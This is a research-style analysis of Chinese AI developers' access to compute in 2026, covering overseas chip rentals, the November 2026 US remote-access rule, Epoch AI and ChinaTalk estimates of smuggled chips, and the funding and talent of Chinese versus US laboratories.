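Until November 2026 a Chinese company could not legally import Nvidia's B200, but it could rent one in Malaysia, because BIS had advised in 2009 that providing computing power through the cloud did not fall under the export rules. It confirmed this in 2014, as a law firm's alert, *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026), explains. An export meant sending hardware, software or technology abroad, and a customer who only ran programs on someone else's machine received none of these. BIS did keep a presumption of denial for Chinese companies that wanted to buy advanced chips for their own sites outside China. ByteDance, the owner of TikTok, would therefore have struggled to buy B200s for a data centre in Johor, but could rent them from another company there.

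Chinese companies openly rented chips abroad. Carnegie Endowment (2026) describes a $1.2 billion deal that gave Tencent access to 15,000 B200s in Japan, or about 37,500 H100e. It adds that many Chinese customers in South-East Asia have reserved capacity for five to seven years. Morales (2026) reports in *China's ByteDance gained access to over 2,000 Nvidia B200 chips* that ByteDance rented chips in Norway from the British company Nscale through a subsidiary in Singapore. That subsidiary provided 73 per cent of Nscale's 2025 revenue, so some chip providers depended heavily on Chinese customers.

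Nobody outside the cloud companies knows the total, but King estimates bounds. The upper bound is about 9 million H100e, which is the 11 million left over after the US laboratories' use, minus chips that were probably not for rent. The lower bound is 670,000 H100e, the sum of the deals that journalists and companies have reported. King thinks the total is probably near the lower bound if the reports are accurate.

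ChinaTalk's estimate is about 1 million, with a range of 600,000 to 1.8 million. Its simulation assigns a range to each known cluster, adds a multiplier for undiscovered ones and draws at random thousands of times. The multiplier is a guess, and the largest single uncertainty is the size of a cluster that Oracle runs for ByteDance in Johor. Renting is one of China's largest sources of compute by both estimates, and the largest by ChinaTalk's.

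It is less clear what these chips can be used for. Carnegie Endowment reports that Alibaba and ByteDance have trained their latest models in South-East Asian data centres. This is hard to reconcile with ChinaTalk, which doubts that Chinese laboratories can use the chips for large training runs because of the delay in sending data over long distances. But the delay between Beijing and Johor should matter little if all the chips for a run are in Johor, since the heavy traffic is between the chips. Customers who rent may also have to share capacity and wait for new chips on the operator's schedule, according to Tom's Hardware's *Chinese AI developers explore renting Nvidia's Rubin GPU in the cloud*.

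### Why the published totals differ

Epoch AI estimates that Chinese companies owned just over 5 per cent of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025. ChinaTalk puts China's total at 2.8 million H100e, or about an eighth of the world's supply. Both shares are of a world total of around 20 million H100e, so Epoch AI's estimate comes to a little over 1 million.

Most of the difference comes from what they count. Epoch AI includes the Nvidia, AMD and Huawei chips that customers in mainland China have bought. It leaves out rented chips, smuggled chips and chips from smaller Chinese designers.

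| Source of compute | ChinaTalk's estimate (H100e) | In Epoch AI's 5 per cent? |
|---|---|---|
| Legal purchases from Nvidia and AMD | 460,000 | Yes |
| Huawei | 700,000 | Yes |
| Other Chinese designers | 200,000 | No |
| Rented abroad | 1,030,000 | No |
| Smuggled | 450,000 | No |
| Total | 2,840,000 | |

The two rows that Epoch AI also counts add up to 1.16 million, or 5.8 per cent of 20 million. The two organisations therefore roughly agree on what Chinese companies legally own, as expected, since ChinaTalk uses much of Epoch AI's data. They disagree more about smuggling, for which Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) gives a higher median of 660,000.

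ChinaTalk also estimated how many chips China would need to train and run its models, and again arrived at about 2.8 million. The match offers limited reassurance, because this demand-side estimate involves even more guesswork than the supply-side one, which ranges from 1.8 million to 4.8 million.

Epoch AI's 5 per cent is a good measure of what the controls on shipping chips have achieved. ChinaTalk's total is a better guide to what Chinese laboratories could train in early 2026. Without smuggled chips, that total is 2.4 million H100e. This is the whole country's legal supply, and Alibaba, ByteDance, Tencent, DeepSeek, Moonshot and many others have to share it. It is only slightly more than the working figure for Anthropic alone. Understanding AI's *A big lesson of my China visit* cites an estimate that OpenAI has about as much compute as the whole Chinese AI industry.

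If a single Chinese developer had a tenth of the legal supply, or 240,000 H100e, the compute ratio R would be about 8. With effective compute growing 15-fold a year, that implies a lag of about nine months, slightly longer than the measured five to eight months. The tenth is an assumption, and it is far too high for some companies. Z.ai's $216 million in research compute spending would rent about 11,000 H100e for a year at the 2026 price, less than half a per cent of China's legal supply. A company of that size is limited by its budget well before it is limited by the country's supply of chips, although scarcity may raise the price it pays.

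### The rule of November 2026

On 16 November 2026 the US government restricted the renting of compute, with a rule that took effect on 19 November. BIS (2026) announced that the Treasury Department and the National Security Council had written the rule. It mainly targets data centres anywhere in the world that provide "significant" compute to companies with headquarters or an ultimate parent in Macau or in Country Group D:5, the countries under a US arms embargo. The group includes China, Russia, Iran and North Korea.

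According to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), "significant" means more than 12 million TPP in total, at one data centre or across several linked ones. That is about 760 H100s or 220 B300s. Data centres count as linked if their operators network them to share resources and work as one.

| Who | What they need | When |
|---|---|---|
| Anyone supplying advanced chips that they know will go to such a data centre | A licence, which BIS considers case by case | From 19 November 2026 |
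| A data centre that already provided this much compute to these companies | A licence to continue, or it risks future export restrictions | By 17 February 2027 |
| Anyone shipping advanced chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand or Brazil | A licence, unless the recipient is a US-based company and the monthly reports are in order | From 19 November 2026, with 30 days' grace for some shipments already on the way |

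According to BIS's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), the five countries carry a higher-than-normal risk of diversion. The licence requirement there applies whether or not the customer is Chinese. A Malaysian company now needs US permission to get B300s for Malaysian clients, while a US cloud company building nearby doesn't.

BIS also closed an obvious way around the rule by requiring a licence when a data centre buys chips for other customers and later starts renting them to a Chinese company above the threshold. Suppliers and data centres have to check who ultimately owns their customers, which should make arrangements such as ByteDance's Singapore subsidiary harder to overlook. *US curbs China's remote access to AI chips in overseas data centres* (Stan, 2026) lists the penalties for countries that tolerate evasion, including import restrictions and new licence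 requirements.

There are still gaps. A Chinese company can rent up to 760 H100s' worth of compute at a data centre that serves no other Chinese customers, and nobody needs a licence. Suppose each H100 performs 10¹⁵ operations a second and the cluster achieves 35 per cent of its top speed. In 90 days it would do

760 × 10¹⁵ × 0.35 × 7.8 × 10⁶ ≈ 2 × 10²⁴ FLOP,

which is half of Epoch AI's estimate for DeepSeek's R1 and about a 250th of the compute behind Grok 4. A company that joined many such sites for one huge run would probably make them linked data centres, and so need a licence. Experiments can run separately at each site, however. Since most research compute goes on work other than final training runs, a patient laboratory could do much of its research below the threshold.

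BIS also exempts commercial recommender systems, such as those that choose videos for social media users. ByteDance runs both recommenders and language models, and both can use the same kind of chip. Inspectors would have to find out which programs a rented cluster was running, which is much harder than counting its chips.

The rule also tightens checks on chip factories. Factories must presume that an advanced processor is for a data centre, and therefore needs a licence, unless they can show otherwise. BIS has now removed some of the ways that designers in countries facing a licence requirement could overcome this presumption. That makes it harder for a Chinese company to have its designs made through a company abroad.

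All these restrictions depend on where a company is headquartered. They don't stop a covert developer in France or the United States from renting the same chips as an ordinary customer if it hides what it is doing with them.

### First effects

If Chinese companies lost all their rented capacity, ChinaTalk's figure for the country's legal supply would fall from 2.4 million H100e to 1.4 million. That would multiply R by about 1.75 for a developer that rents the average share of its compute. With effective compute growing 15-fold a year, the lag would eventually lengthen by about two and a half months.

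Some laboratories would lose much more compute than the average. People familiar with Moonshot AI told The Business Times that the company releases a major model about every six months and expects that interval to grow to 12 months or more if it loses all overseas compute. If the size of the next model is fixed, doubling the training time corresponds to losing about half of the company's compute.

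The lag grows between releases, so it is larger on average when releases are further apart. If Moonshot's models are always five months behind at launch, releases six months apart give an average lag of eight months and a maximum of 11. Releases a year apart raise the average to 11 months and the maximum to 17.

This forecast of the worst case comes from unnamed people, and BIS may grant some licences. But Moonshot's plans show that it depends heavily on overseas chips. Z.ai may also have to delay its next flagship model into 2027, though its problems began before the rule and are partly due to the crackdown on distillation.

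The market began to change before the rule was published. Nvidia's overseas cloud partners already faced a quota of 51 per cent for non-Chinese customers, according to Downing (2026), in *Nvidia cracks down on overseas cloud AI GPU rentals for China*. After the announcement, Asian data centres started looking for American clients to replace Chinese ones. By 24 November the price of renting a B300 had fallen 7 per cent since the end of October, to $7.19 an hour. If the rule caused the fall, it helps licensed developers, because they can rent what Chinese companies give up. But a 7 per cent change in under a month is weak evidence that the rule was the cause, especially while existing customers are still within their 90 days.

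Some of the hardware may leave the rental market. Stan (2026), in *US moves to 'close off indirect access' as Nvidia B300s hit resale*, reports that sellers have listed thousands of B300s for sale since the rule, and that the dealer GPU Mart attributes a surge in sales to the rule. If Chinese companies buy chips they used to rent, the rule will have turned some legal renting into smuggling.

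## Smuggled chips

Nobody can count smuggled chips directly, so every published figure starts from known cases and adds a guess about the rest. Epoch AI's April 2026 estimate is the most detailed, and Epoch published enough of its assumptions for readers to roughly reproduce it. The estimate covers chips that physically entered China in breach of US export rules up to the end of 2025, but not chips that Chinese companies rented abroad.

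A smuggled chip has to leave the legal supply chain outside China and then reach a buyer in China. Epoch AI therefore estimated the quantity of smuggled chips twice, once from evidence of diversion and once from evidence of resale.

### Chips that went missing

Epoch AI based its diversion estimate on allegations from US indictments, plea deals and news investigations. Twelve cases, the smallest involving a student and six chips, add up to about 157,000 chips, or 282,000 H100e. Two cases make up nearly 90 per cent of the total: a US prosecution over servers made by the American company Supermicro (141,000 H100e) and the allegations about Megaspeed, a cloud company in Singapore (111,000 H100e).

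Bloomberg reported that Megaspeed had imported at least 136,000 Nvidia chips, while Nvidia had found about 86,000 at Megaspeed's sites. The Megaspeed figure is based on the difference. Nobody has shown where those roughly 50,000 chips are, so Epoch AI assumes that anywhere from none to all of them reached China. For Supermicro, its range is $1.25 billion to $2.5 billion of servers. It also assumes that about 80 per cent of what prosecutors and journalists allege is accurate.

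The last step corrects for undetected smuggling. Epoch AI assumes that the known cases cover about a quarter of the total, with a range from 10 to 80 per cent. It bases this on detection rates for other crimes, which are about 25 per cent for tax evasion and 33 per cent for corporate fraud. Using the rate for drug smuggling would give a lower figure, but investigators who catch a repeat chip smuggler can often trace the earlier deals too.

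A simplified calculation shows how much the total depends on this assumption. Three-quarters of the Supermicro chips, half of Megaspeed's missing chips and all the chips in the ten smaller cases add up to about 191,000 H100e. Dividing 80 per cent of that, or 153,000, by the detection rate gives the total.

| Share of smuggling that investigators detect | Total smuggled (H100e) |
|---|---|
| 80 per cent | 190,000 |
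| 60 per cent | 255,000 |
| 25 per cent | 610,000 |
| 10 per cent | 1,530,000 |

Epoch AI repeatedly drew random values for all the uncertain inputs and got a median of about 530,000, with a 90 per cent interval from 180,000 to 1.6 million. Varying only the detection rate produces almost the whole interval.

The total also depends on Megaspeed. At a detection rate of 25 per cent, the simplified total is about 430,000 if none of Megaspeed's missing chips reached China and 790,000 if all of them did. Epoch AI treated Megaspeed and Supermicro as separate cases, but they may overlap. According to *DOJ charges three tech executives in Nvidia chip smuggling scheme involving Megaspeed* (Oreskovic, 2026), prosecutors alleged on 8 December 2026 that the defendants in the Supermicro case had diverted servers on behalf of Megaspeed and its customers. If the two cases include the same chips, the total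 is too high. The new charges also make it more likely that Megaspeed's missing chips reached China, which would push the total up.

### Sellers inside China

For the resale estimate, Epoch AI multiplied the number of sellers in China by the number of chips each one sells, a method it took from the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a think tank in Washington. CNAS (2025) searched three Chinese online marketplaces and found 132 listings for restricted chips. Sellers who gave their stock claimed an average of about 1,200 chips per listing for complete servers and 400 for separate cards. This implied a total of around 100,000 H100s in December 2024, though CNAS called the data patchy and probably unreliable.

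Epoch AI assumed between 38 and 150 sellers in 2024, which fits the 70 to 100 that American newspapers found that year. The volume per seller is much less certain, ranging from 204 to 12,000 chips a year. The geometric midpoints of these ranges are about 75 sellers and 1,565 chips, which gives 118,000 chips for the year. Some buyers arrange their own imports, so Epoch AI assumed sellers handle about 82 per cent of the trade. Dividing by that share gives 144,000 chips in total.

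The simulation also allows for a few very large sellers. The Financial Times reported that one firm sold almost $400 million of chips in three months of 2025. For 2024 and 2025 together, the resale method gives a median of about 700,000 H100e, with an interval from 230,000 to 2.3 million. This is close to the diversion estimate, but the two intervals are so wide that they were almost certain to overlap.

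### The combined estimate and earlier ones

Epoch AI averaged random draws from the two estimates and gave more weight to the diversion estimate, because indictments contain specific quantities. The combined median is 660,000 H100e, with a 90 per cent interval from 290,000 to 1.6 million. Despite the weighting, this median is closer to the resale figure, because both distributions have long upper tails and averaging the draws raises the median. Averaging also narrows the interval, which is reasonable only if the two methods don't share errors. Five of the twelve cases appear in both sets of evidence, so the methods may share some errors.

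There were two main earlier estimates. CNAS's *New Paper Warns AI Chip Smuggling to China* (2025) puts the 2024 total between 10,000 and several hundred thousand chips. ChinaTalk used the CNAS model to estimate the total for 2025.

| Period | Earlier estimate (chips) | Epoch AI (chips) | Earlier estimate (H100e) | Epoch AI (H100e) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2024 | 136,000 (CNAS) | 169,000 | 103,000 | 159,000 |
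| 2025 | 216,000 (ChinaTalk) | 280,000 | 312,000 | 480,000 |
| Both years | 378,000 | 466,000 | 452,000 | 663,000 |

These are medians, so the yearly figures don't add up exactly to the totals. Epoch AI's figures are about 25% higher than the earlier estimates for chips but almost 50% higher for compute, because Epoch AI assumes that about half the chips smuggled in 2025 were B200s and B300s, from Nvidia's newer Blackwell generation. All three estimates rest partly on the same CNAS model, so their agreement on chip numbers is weaker evidence than it looks.

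Trade records are a more independent check. China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024 and 2025, but Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of exports to China, according to Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI*. At the prices in the Supermicro case, the $3.2 billion difference would buy about 180,000 H100e, more than a quarter of the combined estimate. Two countries' trade records often disagree for innocent reasons, so the gap is consistent with smuggling but doesn't prove it.

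### What a smuggled chip costs

Epoch AI estimates that resale prices are 1.5 to 2 times the manufacturer's price. Three of its cases are sales of H100-class chips inside China, which work out to $48,000 to $52,000 a chip. In two other cases, the manufacturer's price was about $25,000.

Newer chips offer more compute for the money, even on the black market. The Financial Times found that sellers in China sold more than $1 billion of restricted chips in the three months after Washington tightened its controls in spring 2025, according to Engadget's *$1 billion of NVIDIA AI chips were reportedly sold in China*. Epoch AI converts that to about 44,000 H100 equivalents, or $23,000 each. A buyer of smuggled chips in 2025 could therefore pay slightly less for the same compute than a legal buyer of H100s had paid.

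Huawei is the main alternative for a Chinese company that wants its own hardware. Even at double the manufacturer's price, a smuggled B300 provides 1.7 times as much arithmetic per dollar as Huawei's Ascend 950, but only half as much memory bandwidth per dollar. Smuggled chips are therefore good value for training but poor value for serving users.

For a developer with a fixed budget, paying double for every chip would at most halve its compute. With effective compute growing 15-fold a year, halving it adds about three months to the developer's lag, and a 50 per cent markup adds just under two. The actual delay is shorter, because the budget also covers buildings and electricity, which cost the same whoever sold the chips.

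Smuggled chips have other drawbacks that the price doesn't reflect. Nvidia doesn't provide warranties or support for them, so the buyer has to repair or replace the ones that fail. If a tenth of them failed and couldn't be repaired, each working chip would cost 11 per cent more. The chips also come in small lots. One seller told the New York Times that companies ordered 200 or 300 at a time, and another described an order of 2,000. A buyer who needs tens of thousands of identical chips would have to deal with many sellers and might end up with a mixture of models.

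Sellers and their suppliers bear much of the risk of seizure and charge buyers for it, so the markup puts an upper limit on the share of shipments that the authorities could be seizing. A seller who pays the manufacturer's price and loses a third of all shipments needs a 50 per cent markup just to cover the losses, and one who loses half needs to charge double. Sellers also have other costs and want a profit, so most shipments probably arrive.

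Reuter's account of illegal firms applies to only part of this trade. Selling restricted chips is legal inside China, as Epoch AI notes, so a seller there can advertise openly and operate as an ordinary business. In *Nvidia AI chips worth $1B smuggled to China after Trump export controls*, a distributor compares the trade to a seafood market and adds, "There's no shortage." The people who have to work in secret are those who get the chips out of other countries.

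### Who uses the chips

Researchers and journalists have identified mostly small buyers. C4ADS (2026), a Washington non-profit that investigates illicit networks, searched Chinese government records and found that universities and research institutes bought at least 56 restricted Nvidia chips for $1.7 million between July 2025 and January 2026. Most of those institutions have ties to the government and the defence industry. One of the larger orders in Epoch AI's cases, worth $120 million, was for an electrical appliance company.

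Orders of this size are useful but too small for frontier training. On the assumptions used earlier for rented clusters, 300 H100s running for 90 days would perform about 8 × 10²³ FLOP. An order of 2,000 would provide about 5 × 10²⁴ FLOP, slightly more than it took to train DeepSeek's R1. Matching Grok 4's training compute in 90 days would take roughly 180,000 H100s in one place.

The large cases leave more room for doubt. Prosecutors allege that at least $510 million of Supermicro servers went to China in a few weeks of spring 2025, or about 29,000 H100e at the average price in that case. If a single laboratory had received them all, it could have trained a model with about 20 times R1's compute. But the Department of Justice's *Three Charged with Conspiring to Unlawfully Divert Cutting Edge U.S. Artificial Intelligence* refers to several customers and several destinations in China, and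 names none of them. In December 2026 the US attorney said some of Megaspeed's customers had ties to the Chinese military.

Until November 2026 the largest Chinese developers could also rent large clusters abroad with full support, which was a better option than buying smuggled chips. The black market probably mattered more to organisations that couldn't send their work abroad, such as military institutes, and to firms too small to reserve a cluster. This is an inference from prices and convenience, and the new limits on renting weaken it, because a laboratory that loses its overseas cluster now has a stronger reason to buy smuggled chips.

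Smuggled chips can help a company train a frontier model even if they aren't used for the training. If a cloud company serves its customers with smuggled chips, it can use more of its legal ones for training. The number of smuggled chips in China may therefore be a better guide to the country's training capacity than the list of buyers.

### What enforcement has achieved

The Supermicro case is the largest so far. In March 2026 the Department of Justice charged three people, including Supermicro's co-founder Yih-Shyan Liaw, over about $2.5 billion of servers that a company in South-East Asia had bought in 2024 and 2025. One of them, the contractor Ting-Wei Sun, pleaded guilty to four counts in October (AsiaOne, *Super Micro contractor pleads guilty in scheme to divert AI servers*, 2026), while Liaw denies the charges (Constantin, *Super Micro case ‘fixer’ pleads guilty to sending AI servers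 to China*, 2026). Prosecutors haven't charged Supermicro, which has cut ties with all three. In December they added a new defendant, Shuwei Shao (Department of Justice, *Three Defendants Charged In Superseding Indictment With Conspiring To Divert U.S. Technology*, 2026).

On 23 November 2026, the Commerce Department put Megaspeed and six other companies in Singapore, Malaysia and Thailand on the Entity List with a presumption of denial. Bot Mutiny's *Commerce Adds Megaspeed and Six Other Companies to Entity List* (2026) notes that the rule cites a "significant risk" of diversion and doesn't say that any took place. Megaspeed has denied wrongdoing, according to *US blacklists Megaspeed, targeting firm central to Nvidia crisis* (2026). *U.S. Adds Alibaba-Linked Firm and Megaspeed Entities to Export Blacklist* (2026) describes one of the listed firms, Apex Enterprise Solutions, as a subsidiary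 of Alibaba. Alibaba is one of China's leading AI developers, but the listing is not evidence that it used smuggled chips.

Enforcement was slow in both cases. The Supermicro scheme allegedly began around October 2023, nearly two and a half years before the first charges. Nvidia stopped selling to Megaspeed in June 2025, 17 months before the listing. Rhodium Group's *Recursive Self-Denial* cites reports that officials stalled the listing for months, despite pressure from the Treasury secretary. Late enforcement can close a smuggling route, but it doesn't recover the chips already in China, which can stay useful for years.

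### How much smuggling matters

Epoch AI puts the combined estimate of 660,000 H100e at about a third of all the compute in China, and at the top of its range smuggled chips would be the majority. The share falls to about a fifth if the total includes chips that Chinese companies rent abroad. Smuggled chips make up only about 3 per cent of the world's AI compute. The combined estimate is roughly equal to xAI's compute at the end of 2025 and a third of the working figure for Anthropic.

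Chinese companies could legally use 2.4 million H100e in early 2026. Adding 660,000 smuggled H100e shortens the average Chinese developer's lag by about one month, if effective compute grows 15-fold a year. If the November rule removes all the rented chips, the same smuggled supply shortens the lag by 1.7 months, and a smuggled supply of 1.6 million H100e would shorten it by almost three and a half. Smuggling therefore weakens the chip controls without cancelling them, and it matters more as the legal routes close.

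A developer with no legal supply would be much worse off. The largest single order that any seller described to the New York Times was 2,000 chips, which would cost about $100 million at black-market prices for H100s. That many chips would give the buyer a thousandth of Anthropic's compute, which implies a lag of about 31 months.

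## Capital and talent

A developer's ability to raise money depends mostly on home approval. Most private groups could not raise the $100 million needed for a large order of smuggled chips, but a company that can sell shares to the public could do so easily. The leading Chinese developers cannot legally buy Nvidia's best chips, yet investors gave them billions of dollars in 2026, and they had little trouble staffing their laboratories. Supplier approval matters more when they spend the money.

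### Money from investors

Anthropic went public in November 2026 in the largest share offering in history. It priced 980 million shares at $83 each, for a total of about $81 billion (Ortutay, 2026, *Anthropic to debut on Wall Street with a $1.5 trillion valuation*). Anthropic sold about 956 million of those shares and existing shareholders sold the rest, so the company received roughly $79 billion before fees for only about 5 per cent of its stock.

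In March OpenAI (2026), which is still private, announced $122 billion of committed capital at a valuation of $852 billion. Bloomberg's *OpenAI Valued at $852 Billion After Mega $122 Billion Round* (2026) reports that $35 billion of the $50 billion Amazon promised depends on OpenAI going public or reaching a technological milestone. Nvidia and SoftBank put in $30 billion each. OpenAI buys chips from Nvidia and cloud services from Amazon, so about two-thirds of the round came from its suppliers. A barred developer cannot raise money this way, because Nvidia and Amazon have little reason to finance a customer they may not freely supply.

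DeepSeek had no outside investors until June 2026, when it raised more than 50 billion yuan (about $7.4 billion), according to *Inside DeepSeek's US$7.4 billion funding raise* (Li, 2026). Its founder, Liang Wenfeng, contributed around 20 billion yuan of that, according to *How DeepSeek’s landmark funding cements founder’s grip amid heated AI rivalry* (Jiang, 2026), which leaves about $4.4 billion from everyone else.

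The October round was about twice as large. The Information's *Behind DeepSeek’s $16 Billion Funding* puts it at nearly $16 billion and says the investors included some of China's most powerful state-backed institutions. Yicai Global's *China's DeepSeek Adds Multiple Industrial, Financial Investors in New Fundraiser* (2026) names many of them from company records. Tencent and funds backed by the battery maker CATL each supplied about 9.6 per cent of the money, and the state-owned operator China Mobile supplied 7.7 per cent. The records don't give the total, but earlier reports put it at 105.5 billion yuan ($15.7 billion). The new investors received 17.3 per cent of DeepSeek. DeepSeek therefore sold a stake about three times as large as Anthropic did, for a fifth of the money.

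The US added Z.ai, then called Zhipu, to its Entity List in January 2025, but the list doesn't restrict who can buy the company's shares. A year later Z.ai listed in Hong Kong at HK$116.2 a share and raised about HK$4.35 billion ($560 million). By 31 August the shares had reached HK$1,195 and the company was worth HK$556 billion (about $71 billion), according to Huxiu's *营收涨4倍、亏损20亿，智谱还没证明自己* (2026). Its value had peaked in June at more than HK$1 trillion. *智谱业绩会* (李, 2026) reports that MSCI added Z.ai to its China and emerging-markets indexes on 31 August, so funds that track those indexes now have to hold the shares.

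Since January 2025, a Treasury Department rule has barred Americans from financing Chinese developers that train the largest models, but it exempts publicly traded shares. The rule would keep an American fund out of DeepSeek's private funding rounds, though the fund could still buy Z.ai's listed stock. DeepSeek managed without American money anyway, since nearly all the investors Yicai Global names are Chinese.

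DeepSeek's two rounds come to about $23 billion. OpenAI's round was 5.3 times as large, or 3.8 times without Amazon's conditional money, and Anthropic's offering was 3.5 times as large. Anthropic's offering was about 145 times the size of Z.ai's January offering, but Z.ai could now raise far more. If it sold new shares worth 5 per cent of its August value, it would get about $3.5 billion.

Investors pay more for each dollar of revenue at Chinese developers than at Anthropic, whereas they would presumably pay less if the chip controls frightened them. In August Z.ai was worth about 44 times its annualised revenue (the latest month's revenue multiplied by twelve), while Anthropic's offering valued it at under 19 times. *Moonshot AI seeks $30bn valuation, 7x jump in six months* (Dina, 2026) reports that Moonshot AI sought a $30 billion valuation in June, after its annualised revenue passed $200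 million in April, which is a multiple of up to 150. These multiples are a rough guide at best. Small, fast-growing companies usually get high ones, and Z.ai's offering covered only about 8 per cent of its shares, so a fairly small amount of trading could have set its price. But the multiples are hard to square with the idea that losing supplier approval cuts a company off from capital.

Having both kinds of approval doesn't guarantee money either. Forlini (2026) reports in *OpenAI's revenue growth rate is reportedly stagnating after GPT-6.2's disappointing debut* that OpenAI was struggling in early December to complete a $20 billion funding round, even after cutting its target. The company expected to burn $45 billion in 2026, about twice what DeepSeek raised, but it still had $130 billion on its balance sheet.

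### Money from customers

Reuter's illegal firms could grow only from their own profits. A licensed developer can grow from its revenue and also use that revenue to attract lenders and investors. Anthropic took in $17 billion in the third quarter of 2026, up from $1.4 billion a year earlier (Nolan, 2026, *Anthropic’s growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter*). That is more than DeepSeek's investors supplied in October.

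This income already covers most of what Anthropic spends on its operations. Franzen (2026) reports in *Anthropic files to go public on NASDAQ as $ANT* that the company spent $8.95 billion on compute and infrastructure and $3.15 billion on staff in the first half of the year. Its operations still brought in $3.93 billion more cash than they used, partly because of the timing of customer and supplier payments. More than 1,900 customers had each brought in at least $1 million over the previous year. Nolan (2026) reports in *Anthropic’s S-1 shows $16.3 billion in revenue* that nearly half of Anthropic's revenue comes through the cloud marketplaces of Amazon, Google and Microsoft. A covert developer can't sell through any of these marketplaces without revealing itself.

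A barred developer can sell openly, but so far it sells much less. Caixin's *智谱上半年营收9.54亿元增400% 8月ARR为16亿美元* (2026) reports that Z.ai's revenue in the first half of 2026 was 954 million yuan, about $140 million. That was five times as much as a year earlier, but less than a hundredth of Anthropic's $16.3 billion. Z.ai's August revenue alone was about $130 million, nearly as much as in the whole first half. Even so, it needed investors' money. Huxiu calculates that Z.ai spent 2.2 times its revenue on research and development, and that its extra gross profit covered less than a third of the increase in that spending.

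| Developer | Kind | Raised in 2026 | Annualised revenue |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Fully licensed | $81 billion (public offering, November) | $81 billion (November) |
| OpenAI | Fully licensed | $122 billion (March, $35 billion of it conditional) | $50 billion (end of November) |
| DeepSeek | Barred | $7.4 billion (June) and $15.7 billion (October) | Not disclosed |
| Z.ai | Barred | $0.56 billion (public offering, January) | $1.6 billion (August) |
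| Moonshot AI | Barred | Up to $2 billion sought (June) | Over $0.2 billion (April) |

Anthropic's annualised revenue is about 50 times Z.ai's. Companies calculate this figure in different ways, and one good month can inflate it, but the gap is too wide for that to matter much. The Anthropic figure comes from *Anthropic Says Its Revenue Run Rate Jumped to an $81 Billion* (Ehsan, 2026), and the OpenAI figure comes from Forlini.

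Part of this revenue gap does come from the chip controls. A developer needs more chips for each customer it adds. If Z.ai or Moonshot can't get them, it has to turn customers away or raise its prices, and then it has less to spend on the next model. Anthropic has the same problem on a larger scale. It told investors that it had sometimes wanted more compute than cloud companies were willing to supply. It blamed its third-quarter operating loss of $567 million mostly on compute bought at short notice, which costs much more than compute under long contracts.

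Anthropic responded by signing long contracts that commit it to about $895 billion of spending, most of it on compute and infrastructure. Ortutay reports that $70 billion of this falls due within twelve months. A single equipment lease will cost $125 billion over five years. Anthropic couldn't pay these bills today, so the companies it signed with are in effect giving it credit, based on its revenue and audited accounts. The illegal firms Reuter describes could not get such credit.

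### What a barred developer gets for its money

DeepSeek meant to spend its October funding on training, recruitment and, above all, compute, according to Global Times' *DeepSeek plans to raise $15b in new funding round* (2026). It is also building a large data centre at Ulanqab in Inner Mongolia. At Epoch AI's assumed prices, $10 billion would buy Nvidia B300s equivalent to about 850,000 H100s, if US rules allowed the sale, or 500,000 Huawei Ascend 950s, equivalent to only about 250,000 H100s.

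Effective compute is growing 15-fold a year, so that 3.4-fold difference adds more than five months to the lag. DeepSeek probably couldn't get that many chips anyway, because half a million is a third of what Epoch AI expects Huawei to make in 2026, and Alibaba, Tencent and many others want them too. Once the supply runs out, extra money mostly pushes up the price. Licensed developers can also run into shortages, as Anthropic did, but they are competing for a supply about 25 times as large.

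These figures help separate the part of the lag caused by the restrictions from the part caused by everything else. Anthropic's committed spending for the next twelve months would be three times DeepSeek's if DeepSeek spent all $23 billion on compute in one year, and six times if it spread the money over two. The difference in money alone therefore implies a lag of five to eight months. Having to buy Chinese chips would add about five more.

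The 10-to-13-month total is longer than any recent measurement, but the money had only just arrived, and until November DeepSeek could rent Nvidia's chips abroad at roughly the market price. The rule has also overestimated the lag of Chinese laboratories before. The split between the two causes is probably more reliable than the total, and it suggests that money accounts for at least as much of the lag as chips. This somewhat overstates the role of money, because a Chinese developer with more chips could serve more customers and attract more investment.

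A sanctioned state can raise money through taxes or, in North Korea's case, theft, but it has more trouble finding anyone who will sell it chips. A covert private group has trouble with both. If a very rich backer gave such a group $1 billion a year for compute, that would be a seventieth of Anthropic's commitments for the next twelve months. This implies a lag of about 19 months, even if the group could rent chips at ordinary prices and nobody found out.

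### Where researchers train and work

Most studies of AI talent track researchers who publish at NeurIPS, a leading AI conference. *Global AI Talent Tracker 2.0* (2024), from the American think tank MacroPolo, compares the strongest of these researchers in 2019 and 2022. The share working in the United States fell from 59 to 42 per cent, while the share working in China rose from 11 to 28 per cent. Almost half of the 2022 group had taken their first degree in China.

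Few of the Chinese researchers who had settled in the United States went home. The Carnegie Endowment's *Have Top Chinese AI Researchers Stayed in the United States?* (2025) followed up 100 who were at American institutions in 2019 and found that 87 were still there in 2025. China's share probably grew mainly because more researchers built their careers at home from the start.

DeepSeek's staff fit that pattern. Zegart and Johnston (2025), in *A Deep Peek into DeepSeek AI's Talent and Implications for US Innovation*, traced the careers of more than 200 researchers credited on five DeepSeek papers published between January 2024 and February 2025. More than half had never studied or worked outside China. Nearly a quarter had spent time at American institutions, and most of those had returned to China. Author lists don't show who had the crucial ideas, so researchers with foreign training may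 have contributed more than their share of the list. Still, DeepSeek built R1 with a team whose members mostly didn't need a visa or a foreign employer.

American laboratories can pay far more. Anthropic's staff costs for the first half of the year come to nearly $600,000 per employee, based on its headcount of 5,300 at the end of September, and to more if the company was smaller during those six months. Z.ai's entire research and development budget for the same period, including chips, was about a tenth of Anthropic's staff costs. A public listing also helps, because employees can eventually sell the shares they receive as pay, and both Z.ai and Anthropic can offer this.

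Chinese developers also compete with each other for staff. A DIGITIMES commentary in April 2026 linked DeepSeek's new interest in outside money to a talent drain. Luo Fuli, who had worked on one of DeepSeek's earlier models, went to the phone maker Xiaomi, so at least some of the staff DeepSeek loses stay in China. Chinese developers also hire from abroad. In 2025 Tencent, which can't freely buy the best chips, hired the researcher Yao Shunyu from OpenAI, a fully licensed developer.

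### Visas and travel

The US lead in talent depends on immigration, which has little to do with whether developers follow AI rules. In September 2025 President Trump imposed a $100,000 payment on new petitions, for workers outside the country, for the H-1B, the main US work visa for skilled foreigners. The order was to last a year unless extended. The Department of Homeland Security then replaced the random lottery for these visas with one that favours higher-paid workers.

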